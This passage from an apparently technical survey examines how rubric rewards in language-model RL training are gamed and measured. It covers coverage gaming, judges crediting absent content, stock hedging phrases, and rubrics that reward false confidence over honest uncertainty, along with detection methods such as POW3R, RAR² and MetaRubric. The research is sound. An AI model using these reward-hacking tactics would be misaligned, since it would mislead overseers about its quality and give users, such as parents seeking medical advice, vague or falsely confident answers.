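| Response | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Criterion 5 | Expert's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
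| Concise A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Concise B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Concise C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Exhaustive D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Exhaustive E | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Exhaustive F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

An analyst can now calculate two correlations for each criterion. The first is the item-total correlation, called item-rest here because the total leaves out the criterion itself. The second is the item-quality correlation, which uses the expert's ratings instead of the total.

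| Criterion | Item-rest correlation | Item-quality correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.28 | 0.00 |
| 2 | +0.13 | −0.18 |
| 3 | +0.37 | −0.56 |
| 4 | +0.37 | −0.84 |
| 5 | +0.53 | −0.84 |

An analyst who kept the criteria with the highest item-rest correlations would keep exactly those that reward coverage. Criterion 5 appears to be the best in the rubric, but only the lowest-rated responses meet it. The only criterion that doesn't favour poorer answers is criterion 1, which appears to be the worst.

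Choosing better parameters would not let RRT correct this ranking. Responses D and E meet every criterion that any concise response meets, plus at least one more, so they receive higher rewards for any positive values of a. The same is true of F compared with C. The poorer answer therefore wins seven of the nine comparisons between a concise and an exhaustive response. In the other two, the concise response would win only if criterion 1 outweighed three other criteria, even though it fits the rest of the rubric worst.

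Geoff Masters explains in *Item discrimination* (1988) that an item can discriminate very well because it also measures a second, unwanted trait that accompanies the intended one, such as test-wiseness (skill at taking tests). He adds that weighting items by their discrimination can make the problem worse.

Masters (1993), in *Undesirable Item Discrimination*, describes a German listening test for Dutch students in which one item separated native speakers from the students unusually well. It used a conversation about German politics, which the native speakers knew more about, so the item partly measured political knowledge. The test's developer deleted it. Masters also lists combining two items into one as a cause of excessive discrimination, and two-part criteria are common in rubrics.

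Coverage can do more harm than political knowledge did in that test. Native speakers did understand German better, so the unwanted trait and the intended one favoured the same people. In rubric training, coverage may start out as a sign of a good answer and then stop being one as the policy learns to produce more of it. The estimated discriminations can remain high throughout, because scores on the criteria still correlate with each other.

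RRT's medical and science rubrics came from the same collection that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, where answers that met more presence-based criteria were longer. Coverage is therefore a plausible candidate for the trait that RRT inferred, but Mahmoud and colleagues' evidence is correlational and comes from a different reward. RRT's shorter responses suggest that the trait was not only coverage. Correlating RRT's quality estimates with rubric-free ratings of the same responses would settle the question, but nobody appears to have done this.

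### Measuring discrimination against an outside rating

Discrimination is still useful in this example, because the gamed criteria are easy to identify from the second column of correlations. Lertap, an item analysis program, normally reports item-rest correlations, but it also lets the user correlate items with a score from outside the test instead. An item model could do the same by taking q from an outside rating and fitting a to the verdicts, but it would have to allow negative values of a.

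Several rubric methods already use outside judgments. *PReMISE* (2026) takes pairs of responses in which one is known to be preferred, and drops a criterion unless the preferred response scores higher on it in a large enough share of the pairs. Its example is length, which may distinguish many pairs even though the longer response is preferred only half the time. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) estimates weights from the prompt and the rubric, much as RRT's network estimates its parameters, but its goal is scores that rank responses as people would.

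The method in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), which rates search results, is the closest to an item model. A language model first ranks the documents found for each query by comparing them. It then marks five yes-or-no criteria, and a two-parameter item model estimates their discriminations without changing the ranking. "Thorough treatment" had the lowest discrimination, at 0.69, while the other four were between 0.94 and 1.17. It was also by far the hardest criterion to meet, so one shouldn't read too much into the difference. The same language model supplied the comparisons and the criterion verdicts, so a bias in the model could affect both.

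Human ratings avoid that problem but are expensive and noisy. To check their scores, Schmidt and colleagues paid 46 annotators $35 an hour for 7,080 grades on 2,268 documents. Two annotators' grades of the same document correlated at only about 0.57. With that much noise, a true correlation of −0.84 between a criterion and quality would shrink to −0.64 when measured against one annotator's grades, or −0.75 against the average of three.

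Language models are cheaper, but still add a good deal to the cost of training. Comparing every pair among eight rollouts in both orders takes 56 comparisons per prompt, or about 1,800 for the 32 prompts in one of Yazdani and colleagues' training steps. This adds 23% to the requests an ordinary medical step needs, or 70% with a panel of three models. Each comparison also involves two full responses. The models may also disagree, as the two science judges in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had opposite preferences.

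We could learn little about a single criterion from eight responses, even if they were rated perfectly. A criterion unrelated to quality would still show a correlation beyond ±0.71 by chance about one time in twenty, and with 48 responses that threshold falls only to about ±0.28. An audit therefore needs many more responses per prompt than training normally produces, or it must pool similar criteria, which carries risks.

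Even if developers could rate every rollout, it would make more sense to rate a sample from time to time, use the results to review criteria, and keep some of the judges out of training altogether. If the rating became the reward, the policy would learn to exploit the rating's weaknesses too, and the developers would lose their independent check.

A negative correlation with quality also doesn't prove that a criterion requires something bad. In the invented example, criterion 5 might require a useful warning that only the exhaustive responses happened to include. If the reward penalised the warning, the policy would learn to leave it out.

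*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) addresses this by editing responses. In one example, the question is which of four numbers is prime, and a proposed criterion requires at least two separate reasoning steps. Removing those steps from a good answer made it worse, but only because the edit also removed the justification. When the researchers instead started with an answer that justified its choice without separate steps, adding them did not improve it, so the method rejected the criterion. Like the earlier editing experiments, this method shows directly how a change affects an answer, but it requires new edits and comparisons for every criterion.

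## Weighting and filtering criteria by how verdicts vary

Outside ratings are expensive, so several groups have tried to improve rubric rewards using only the judge's own verdicts. Their methods measure how much the verdicts on a criterion differ, either between rollouts or between repeated readings of the same rollout, and then reweight or drop the criterion accordingly.

### Criteria on which all rollouts agree

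At any moment in training, a large part of a rubric is idle, because a criterion doesn't affect GRPO's advantages when all rollouts get the same verdict on it. Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how common this is for two policies that had not yet been trained on rubrics, using 1,300 prompts from HealthBench and a collection of image tasks. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every rollout, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. The weights that people had assigned didn't show which criteria were idle, since about half of the highest-weighted ones were.

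*RuACT* (2026) reports a larger share during training. Its data come from training Qwen3-4B on the medical prompts of Gunjal and colleagues, and cover 122,768 pairings of a criterion with a group of rollouts. All the rollouts met the criterion in 35.7% of pairings and all failed it in 25.2%. When all failed, the policy was rarely incapable of meeting the criterion. In a test on 100 such criteria, adding the criterion to the prompt raised the untrained model's success rate from 1.1% to 91.3%.

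### POW3R and weighting by contrast

Tyagi and colleagues, who like Mahmoud and colleagues work largely at Scale AI, propose a method called POW3R that gives more weight to criteria on which the current rollouts differ. It first sorts a rubric's criteria into categories, such as accuracy and completeness, and gives each category the same total weight. Within a category, it multiplies the human weight of criterion j by a factor

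αⱼ = 0.5 + 0.5 gⱼ / ḡ, kept between 0.67 and 1.5

where gⱼ is the standard deviation of the criterion's verdicts across 16 rollouts, and ḡ is the weighted average of these standard deviations in the category. If a share p of the rollouts meets the criterion, its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which peaks at 0.5 when exactly half of them do. After each pass through the training prompts, the factor moves a fifth of the way to its new value.

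Suppose a category has four criteria of equal weight. Half of the rollouts meet the first criterion, and all rollouts receive the same verdict on each of the other three. If this continues, the factors approach 1.5 for the first criterion and 0.67 for the rest, so the first criterion's share of the category's weight rises from 25% to 43%.

Tyagi and colleagues emphasise that POW3R widens the spread of rewards within a group by 25% to 37%, but this has less effect than it seems to, because GRPO divides by that spread. *RuACT* points out that the weight on a unanimous criterion shrinks the differences between rewards and their standard deviation by the same factor. If the rubric had only the category in the example, the advantages would stay the same. POW3R matters because it changes the balance between criteria on which the rollouts differ, both within a category and between categories.

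On the hard subset of HealthBench, the method gave these scores, averaged over three runs:

| Policy | Untrained | Ordinary weighted sum | Equal weight per category | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R beat the ordinary weighted sum by 2.5 points on average, but 1.1 of those points came from giving each category equal weight, which doesn't use the spread of verdicts. The pattern was similar on the image tasks, where POW3R also learned faster. It reached a score of 46 by step 83, whereas the weighted sum took 249 steps. On six outside tests of image understanding, policies trained with POW3R scored about as well as the others or slightly better.

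Other groups have found smaller gains. In the *RuACT* experiments, a reweighting method modelled on POW3R beat ordinary GRPO by 0.8 points with Qwen3-4B and 0.2 points with a smaller model. Yazdani and colleagues compared POW3R with DIVA, a method by Cook and colleagues (2026) that also weights criteria by the variance of their verdicts. On Qwen3.5-4B, POW3R scored 0.9 weighted rubric points above ordinary GRPO, and DIVA scored 0.7 below it. Yazdani and colleagues ran each method once, so DIVA's deficit could be due to chance.

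*Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) scores rollouts on five classes of criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and finds that the combined reward varies less than the reward for any single class. Its method, ARL, therefore trains on one class at a time. Low variance alone is a weak reason for this, again because GRPO rescales the reward. Training on completeness alone also looks risky, because nothing in the reward then counteracts coverage gaming.

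Tyagi and colleagues evaluated POW3R's medical answers only with rubrics. They don't report how long the answers became or whether readers without the rubric preferred them, so we can't tell whether POW3R increases or reduces coverage gaming.

The formula could give more weight to criteria that the policy is gaming and less to criteria that catch rare but dangerous faults. In Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical run, the rate at which the policy met criteria for disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. If a single criterion followed this path, its standard deviation would stay between 0.44 and the maximum of 0.5, so POW3R would treat it as one of the most useful criteria in the rubric while the policy was learning the stock phrase. By contrast, if one of 16 rollouts recommends a drug dose for the feverish baby without knowing the baby's weight, the criterion against this has a standard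 deviation of only 0.24. Paired with an equally weighted criterion that half of the rollouts meet, it would lose 17% of its weight, and the other would gain 17%.

### Judging every rollout several times

Verdicts can also vary between rollouts because the judge is inconsistent. *RAR²* (Yin, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tencent and three universities, separates this inconsistency from real differences between responses by asking the judge about the same response several times.

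Let h be the probability that the judge credits a particular response with a criterion. The variance of single verdicts across a group then splits into two parts:

variance of verdicts = variance of h + average of h(1 − h)

The variance in a criterion's verdicts comes partly from differences between responses and partly from judge noise. If the judge marks each response only once, only the total variance can be measured, so POW3R can't separate a criterion that divides the responses from one on which the verdicts are random. Averaging K verdicts per response leaves the variance from differences between responses unchanged and divides the noise variance by K. Yin and colleagues define a criterion's reliability as the share of the variance in these averages that comes from differences between responses.

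Three invented criteria show the calculation, with four responses and five readings of each.

| | Criterion A | Criterion B | Criterion C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times credited, by response | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Noise in a single verdict | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Noise left after averaging five | 0 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Variance of the four averages | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Estimated reliability | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
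| Probability that reliability is at least one half | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Decision | keep | drop | drop |

For criterion B, the four averages are 0.8, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, and their variance is 0.12. Subtracting the remaining noise of 0.04 leaves 0.08 for differences between responses, which is 0.67 of the observed variance. For criterion C, the noise exceeds the observed variance, so the estimate is zero. If each response had been read only once, all three criteria could have produced the same verdicts: met, met, not met, not met.

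Estimates from so few verdicts are unstable, so Yin and colleagues base the decision on the probability in the second-last row. They get it from a Beta-Binomial model, which treats the number of credits a response receives as a binomial count and assumes that h follows a beta distribution across responses. Before any verdicts are included, the model gives a 48% probability that the reliability is at least one half. A criterion stays if the verdicts raise this to 55% or more. Criterion B falls short because the starting probability is below that threshold and four responses provide little evidence to raise it. Criteria with a weight of at least 8, positive or negative, always stay, as do criteria with too little evidence to judge.

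Yin and colleagues trained two policies with 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The table shows average scores over five test sets from medicine, finance, law and other professions, with three runs per method.

| Policy | Standard rubric reward | ARL | POW3R | RAR² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.62 | 31.30 | 32.10 | 33.71 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 43.85 | 44.56 | 45.61 | 47.51 |

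RAR² beat the standard reward by 3.09 and 3.66 points. Dropping the same number of criteria at random made the smaller policy worse than the standard reward on every test set, so the gain depends on which criteria RAR² drops. Its lead over POW3R was largest when the judge used little reasoning, as one would expect if RAR² works by removing judge noise.

On HealthBench, more than 40% of the signals were unstable, meaning roughly that the judge gave conflicting verdicts on over a quarter of the responses. RAR² keeps many of these criteria, because a noisy criterion can still pass if the responses differ enough.

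The method is also sensitive to its threshold. On HealthBench, the smaller policy scored 46.7 with a threshold of 0.40, 49.7 with 0.55 and 44.6 with 0.70, compared with 46.2 for the standard reward. At 0.70, the method dropped about a quarter of the criteria, evidently including useful ones. A developer who chose a slightly wrong threshold for a new dataset could therefore lose more than the method gains.

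In this study, unlike most of those so far, people compared whole answers without scoring them on a rubric. For each of 100 HealthBench questions, experts saw two unlabelled answers in random order, one from the policy trained with RAR² and one from the policy trained with the standard reward. They preferred the RAR² answer 72 times and the standard-reward answer 9 times, with 19 ties. On questions from PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks, the result was 79 to 18 in favour of RAR².

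These large margins are good evidence that unstable verdicts do real damage. They are weaker evidence about coverage gaming, because both policies had trained on rubrics and the experts did not compare either with the untrained model. The training reward also included a length penalty, which Yin and colleagues describe only in their account of RAR². If the standard policy trained without it, shorter answers could explain some of the preference.

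### Repeatable verdicts can be wrong

Repeating a judgment reveals random errors but not errors that the judge makes every time. Greedy decoding, in which the judge always picks its most likely next word, makes verdicts steadier by removing the randomness. Yin and colleagues found that it also lowered the judge's agreement with experts by more than 15% on both HealthBench and PRBench, compared with the same judge using a high level of reasoning. A developer who chose between the two settings by stability alone would have picked the less accurate one.

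They also had three strong models grade 100 fixed answers four times each:

| Judge | Average score | Answers with the same total in all four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 26.9 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.2 | 62% |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 30.4 | 40% |

Even the most consistent judge gave different totals across repetitions for about a quarter of the answers. The judges' averages differ by up to 3.5 points, so at most one of them can be right. More repetitions would only measure each judge's average more precisely.

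Yin and colleagues report that RAR²'s decisions agreed with experts on more than 95% of items, which suggests that the verdicts it keeps are accurate as well as stable, but it is hard to see how the filter could produce this figure. On PRBench, the standard reward's verdicts contradicted the experts on 27.8% of items, and those of RAR² on only 1.8%. RAR² dropped 15.1% of the items. Dropping some verdicts doesn't correct the others, so even if every dropped verdict had been wrong, at least 12.7% of the items should still have had a wrong verdict. The experts labelled the items separately for RAR², with "drop" as a third option, but that alone doesn't obviously explain the gap. The blind comparison of whole answers is better evidence for the method.

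### Internal consistency on answers with known errors

A developer with only one verdict per criterion might turn to internal consistency, which measures whether the criteria in a rubric rise and fall together. The usual coefficient for yes-or-no items is KR-20, named after Kuder and Richardson:

KR-20 = k / (k − 1) × (1 − Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / s²)

Here k is the number of criteria, pⱼ is the share of responses that meet criterion j, and s² is the variance of the total scores. If the criteria are uncorrelated, s² equals the sum of their separate variances and KR-20 is 0. The more positively correlated they are, the larger s² becomes and the closer KR-20 gets to 1.

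Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested what this coefficient shows about a judge. Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements. Every answer included a random selection of the statements and often replaced the missing ones with distractors, which were sentences on the same topic with different content. The correct verdicts were therefore known. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers and returned usable verdicts for 180 of them.

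The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent statements and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. For example, an answer about refrigerators said that expansion cools the refrigerant but never mentioned an expansion valve, and the judge still credited it with a statement about the valve. Yet KR-20 was almost the same on the judge's verdicts (0.5223) as on the correct ones (0.5231), so it was not a measure of the judge's quality.

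The reason is that KR-20 has nothing to compare the judge with. The data form a table with one row per response and one column per criterion, and a single judge with a single prompt fills in every cell. The coefficient can separate differences between rows, differences between columns and what is left over. Judge error can turn up in any of these:

- If the judge is lenient towards one response on many criteria, that response looks better.
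- If it is lenient towards many responses on one criterion, that criterion looks easier.
- If its errors follow no pattern, they look like ordinary inconsistency between the criteria.

Errors can therefore push KR-20 up or down. When Zhu added random errors to the correct verdicts at the judge's actual error rates, KR-20 fell to 0.470 on average. The judge's real errors clustered within responses and questions, which brought it back up to 0.522. The judge's KR-20 therefore matches that of the correct verdicts almost exactly, but partly by coincidence. Coverage gaming would cause the same kind of clustering and make a rubric look more consistent.

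KR-20 also depends heavily on how much the responses vary in quality. In simulations with the judge's error rate fixed at 4.72%, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by increasing only that variation. Rollouts from a single policy vary little, so a low value may be weak evidence about either the judge or the rubric.

A moderate KR-20 gives little reassurance. The six invented responses in the previous section, where the exhaustive answers met most of the criteria, also have a KR-20 of 0.52, even though their total scores correlate at −0.93 with the expert's ratings.

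Zhu's results for single criteria are more useful. The 85 errors fell on 34 of the 130 checklist lines, and five lines accounted for 25 of the errors. If errors are this concentrated in real rubrics, developers could remove a good part of them by rewriting a few criteria. They would need correct labels to find those criteria, though only for a sample of responses. Errors may be less concentrated in real rubrics, however. Zhu's answers repeated the checklist statements word for word, which made judging closer to spotting a sentence than to assessing medical advice, and the study covers only one judge.

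### How a gamed criterion passes the filters

Suppose a criterion requires telling the parent to have a doctor see the baby today, and the policy learns that "see a doctor if you are worried" earns credit for it. Eight of 16 rollouts contain the phrase, and the judge wrongly credits all eight every time it reads them. The other eight don't mention a doctor and never get credit. The criterion therefore has the largest possible spread between rollouts and no judge noise. POW3R would tend to raise its weight, and RAR² would keep it. If the credited rollouts also meet many other criteria, Rubric Response Theory would give the criterion a high discrimination, and the criterion would also raise KR-20.

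Filtering by stability is more likely to help when the judge's verdicts vary between readings, but it can then remove the criterion that distinguishes good advice from hedging. Suppose instead that eight rollouts clearly tell the parent to go today and get credit in all five readings, while the eight hedged ones get credit in three. The averages are 1 and 0.6, with a variance of 0.043, of which 0.03 is judge noise. The estimated reliability is only 0.30, so the filter would drop the criterion. The policy would then get no credit from it for either the hedge or the correct advice. If the criterion's weight is high enough for RAR² to keep it, a hedge still earns 60% of the credit. The policy can then improve its reward either by giving clear advice or by finding a vaguer sentence that the judge accepts every time.

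Once all 16 rollouts contain a phrase that the judge always accepts, the spread falls to zero and the criterion looks merely easy. POW3R reduces its weight, which by itself has no effect on the advantages. The criterion still helps to preserve the phrase, because a rollout without it would be the only one to fail. If the rollouts were otherwise equal, that rollout would get an advantage close to −4, and training would strongly discourage leaving the phrase out.

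Responses that all pass a criterion may not meet it equally well. *RuACT* used a separate judge to score how well each response fulfilled a criterion that all of them had met, and the scores differed for 71% of such criteria. That judge was also a language model, so the exact share is uncertain. But the original verdicts are all passes whether the policy has learned to do what the criterion asks or only to imitate it, so no statistic based on their spread can distinguish the two cases.

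## Credit for absent content and the guessing floor

An experimenter can test whether a pass reflects real content by deleting that content and asking the judge again. Fan and Yoon did this with two judges that they also used for training. Their results give reason to worry about the guessing floor, the chance that even a very poor response gets credit, although Fan and Yoon didn't measure it directly.

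### The deletion test

Fan and Yoon took 1,000 rollouts that had received credit during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit removed all the information or actions that a target criterion requires but kept the generic statements. The other, a control, removed generic statements and kept the required content. The judges then marked the original and both edits using the training instructions. The table shows how often a criterion that had earned credit in the original kept it after each edit.

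| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that checked for the required content would have withdrawn nearly all the credit in the first column. Fan and Yoon describe the text that earns such credit as empty assurances, generic safety advice and defensive qualifications.

The result depends on how thoroughly GPT-5.5 deleted the content, since a leftover half-sentence could justify some of the remaining credit. Some of the originals may also have lacked the content, in which case the judge repeated its earlier mistake of crediting it. That would still be credit for absent content, but 82.0% would then not be the chance that the judge overlooks a new omission.

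The editing experiment in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gave a similar result. Deleting the critical recommendation from clinical answers lowered the reward by only 0.9 points out of 100. The medical rubrics have around 30 criteria, so failing one of average weight should lower the reward by about three points. The study also tried a fixed criterion that required the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The training judge marked this criterion unmet for 54.0% of the original answers, 57.1% of those without their key sentence and 56.3% of harmless paraphrases. Removing the key sentence therefore raised the unmet rate hardly more than rewording the answer did.

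Stronger judges also give credit for absent content, and the error occurs in other tasks too. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) gives examples from research reports and coding. One judge passed a table row that stated the market, study period and main conclusion but lacked the fields the criterion required. GPT-5.4 passed a criterion about merging repetitive software tests when some had been merged but others were still repetitive.

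### What an omission costs the policy

In the rubric for the feverish baby, the instruction to see a doctor today has a weight of 1.0 out of 3.2, so replacing it with a vague remark should lower the reward by 0.31. If the judge still gives credit 69.8% of the time, the expected loss falls to 0.09, which the policy can make up for by mentioning fluids. With GPT-4o-mini's rate, the expected loss is 0.06.

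If the judge credits both a rollout that gives the instruction and one that omits it, which of them GRPO reinforces depends on the rest of the rubric. When Fan and Yoon replayed recorded groups of rollouts, they also found that removing a single undeserved award could change the sign of an advantage, as it did for Response B. They don't say how often this happens.

They also trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench, once with each judge. In both runs, the training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. The stronger judges had different instructions, and all three had to agree before a criterion counted as met. These differences could explain a constant gap between the two scores, but not the decline. Credit for absent content persisted throughout both runs.

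### When hedging is the honest answer

A rubric that forbids hedges can reward false confidence. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects 169 tasks that require a conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest response has to say that the evidence is insufficient. One task requires a single probability that ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19, although the evidence includes no prevention trials.

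Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric for this task that gave 15 of 100 points for avoiding any uncertain language and 20 for putting the preventive probability at 0.0%. Another model, writing to exploit the rubric, asserted a probability of 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36. A criterion that rewards avoiding uncertain language would have negative discrimination on such a task, because the better answer fails it.

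Qin and colleagues tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks. On 8% to 26% of those tasks, depending on the model, an answer with unsupported claims scored at least as high as the honest one. These rates are uncertain because a language model verifier decided which claims were unsupported. Three configurations of that verifier gave rates of 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6% on the same 45 answers.

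Criteria can also reward hedging by accident. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) describes a way to spoil good criteria deliberately by making them depend on surface features such as keywords, length or hedging. A better criterion would specify what the response must be certain about. In the baby's case, it would require an unconditional instruction to see a doctor today but allow uncertainty about the diagnosis.

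### Requiring evidence for credit

Fan and Yoon's method, MetaRubric, changes how the judge awards credit. For each criterion, the judge gives three scores between 0 and 1:

- satisfaction: whether the response fulfils the requirement
- coverage: whether the required information or action is present
- support: whether the response and the permitted evidence back it up

The criterion earns the lowest of the three scores. A response that never asks where the patient lives should get zero for coverage, even if it otherwise seems to fit the criterion well. A response that states the wrong sample size covers the topic but fails on satisfaction.

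The rubric reward is then

R = min(S, U) × (1 + Q) / 2

where S is the weighted rubric score, U measures how well the evidence supports the response's claims as a whole, and Q is the lowest of its scores for relevance, coherence and concision. A thoroughly padded response with Q = 0 loses half its reward. On some tasks, a small reader model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the response, and its score adds up to 0.3 to the reward.

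If the judge erred independently on each of the three scores 69.8% of the time, all three would be wrong together only 34% of the time. But it gives all three in one reply, so a single misreading could raise them all. Fan and Yoon don't report repeating the deletion test with the new scoring.

MetaRubric also revises the rubric during training. It gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails, and rewrites loose wording, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". Each revision must increase the agreement between the judge and a reference panel. In the configuration Fan and Yoon published for HealthBench, the panel's model is GPT-5.4-mini, which kept 69.8% of the credit in the deletion test.

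The clearest results come from PubMedQA, a test of 500 biomedical questions with known answers. The table shows the percentage answered correctly. The alternatives to GRPO are training algorithms that turn rewards into updates differently.

| Policy | Untrained | GRPO | Best alternative to GRPO | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
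| Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

MetaRubric beat GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points, but it beat the best alternative by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. That lead is smaller than the standard error of about 1.9 points for a score near 77% on 500 questions, and each configuration had only one training run. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hard subset, MetaRubric beat GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points, but one of the alternatives narrowly beat MetaRubric on Qwen3-4B.

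The evidence checks account for only part of the gain. Removing them lowered the HealthBench score by 1.22 points, while freezing the rubric's wording and weights lowered it by 3.17. Training a new policy on the final, revised rubric gave a score of 9.04, below the 10.56 from GRPO with the original rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the revisions help because they match the policy's errors at each stage.

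*OPD Before RL* checked the responses that praised themselves more directly, by requiring the judge to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. This requirement was part of the re-marking that cut the score of those responses by about half. Such a check also helps where item statistics have no variation to analyse, as when all eight responses in a group get full credit. That happened in 41.2% of the groups at that stage of training.

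### The three-parameter model

The item curve with discrimination a, difficulty b and floor c is the three-parameter logistic model that Allan Birnbaum and Frederic Lord developed for multiple-choice tests. With a floor, the Fisher information from one verdict is

I(q) = a² × (1 − P)/P × ((P − c)/(1 − c))²

The table varies only the floor of a criterion with a = 1 and b = 0. The value 0.104 is the rate at which the judge in Zhu's experiment accepted absent statements, and 0.698 is GPT-5.4-mini's retention rate. Both values are illustrative, because neither study measured a floor.

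| Floor c | Chance of credit at q = −2 | Chance of credit at q = 0 | Information at q = −2 | Information at q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.105 | 0.25 |
| 0.104 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.053 | 0.20 |
| 0.698 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

With the highest floor, a poor response gets credit almost three times in four. For responses of average quality, one verdict without a floor is as informative as nearly six verdicts with that floor, and for poor responses it is as informative as about 20.

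A reward built on this model would discount credit that is probably due to luck. For a response with an estimated quality of −2, a criterion with c = 0.698 would have 16% of the influence it would have in a model with no floor. At an estimated quality of +2, it would have 91%. The discount helps when a response that fails most criteria gets credit for one by accident. A response that games many criteria at once gets a high quality estimate, so the discount nearly disappears when it is most needed.

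### Why retention is not the floor

The deletion test starts from responses that already had credit, so it over-represents criteria on which the judge is lenient. Take 100 invented criteria with one response each. Fifty are vague, and the judge credits 40 of them whatever the response contains. The other fifty are precise, and the judge credits only the 10 whose responses contain the required content. If the experimenter deletes the required content from the 50 credited responses, 40 keep their credit, so retention is 80%. If the experimenter deleted it from all 100 responses, the same 40 would receive credit, a rate of 40%.

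The guessing floor describes responses that are poor overall, whereas the 40% rate describes responses that lack one piece of content but may otherwise be good. A judge may infer the missing piece from a competent answer around it, so the floor could be lower than 40%. It could also be higher if the poor responses are full of phrases that the judge tends to reward.

The error rates Mahmoud and colleagues measured when choosing their judges need a different correction, because they are shares of all verdicts, including those on criteria the response met. If the untrained model failed about 70% of the medical criteria, which roughly matches their later figures, GPT-4o-mini's 10.3% error rate means it wrongly credited about 15% of the failed criteria. On the same assumption, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a candidate they rejected, had an error rate of 37.1% and credited about 53% of them.

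### Estimating a floor without poor responses

A floor shows up clearly only among responses far below the criterion's difficulty. Elsewhere, a flatter and easier criterion without a floor can produce almost the same curve:

| Quality q | a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.2 | a = 0.8, b = −0.56, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| −1 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| +1 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

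Even an analyst who knew the quality of every response would need more than 8,000 responses at q = 0 to tell these two curves apart with reasonable confidence. At q = −3, about 60 would be enough. But if quality follows a normal distribution, only about one response in 740 is that poor, so a group of 16 rollouts will rarely include one.

On a multiple-choice test, an analyst can use the chance level, such as one quarter for four options, as a first estimate of the guessing floor, though it can be badly wrong. Fan and Yoon's reader model answered four-option questions about HealthBench cases and got only 6.9% right when given responses from one weak model. Attractive wrong options may have misled it, and invalid replies also counted as wrong. Open-ended criteria have no chance level to start from.

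Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, had much better data. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks and, after filtering, fitted a model with a fourth parameter, the ceiling d:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(q − b)))

They aimed to find questions with wrong answer keys, not lucky guesses. They fitted each question's curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. If d = 0 fits better, strong models agree with the key less often than weak ones, which suggests the key is wrong. Among the 200 questions with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong keys, leaving out questions with no clear best answer. GPT-5.4 supplied the labels for this check and could share errors with the models that produced the data.

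Fixing the guessing floor at the chance level, instead of estimating it for each question, harmed the fit more than any other change to the parameter limits. The method also needed many different models. Among the 100 most suspicious questions, the share with wrong answer keys was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Rollouts from a single policy would probably give an even lower share.

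The same test could in principle find criteria that the best responses fail, such as a ban on expressing uncertainty. However, Land and Bikel first estimate each model's ability from questions that agree with the overall ranking. If a rubric mostly rewards coverage, their method would therefore have the same weakness as an item-total correlation.

Another of Land and Bikel's findings looks more like the result of gaming. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 matched 78% of the suspicious keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel think its training data may have included the benchmark data, or that it may have been over-optimised for the benchmarks. A policy would deserve similar suspicion if it met criteria that stronger, independent models fail.

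Developers can avoid much of the estimation problem by producing poor responses on purpose. For each prompt, they could judge an empty response, a stock answer on the general topic, and good answers with the required content removed. The empty response is the least useful, because a policy in training has little reason to write one. Developers would need about 20 poor responses per criterion to estimate a floor of 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. They can reuse the same responses for every criterion on a prompt, so judging them takes most of the effort.

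### A floor that moves during training

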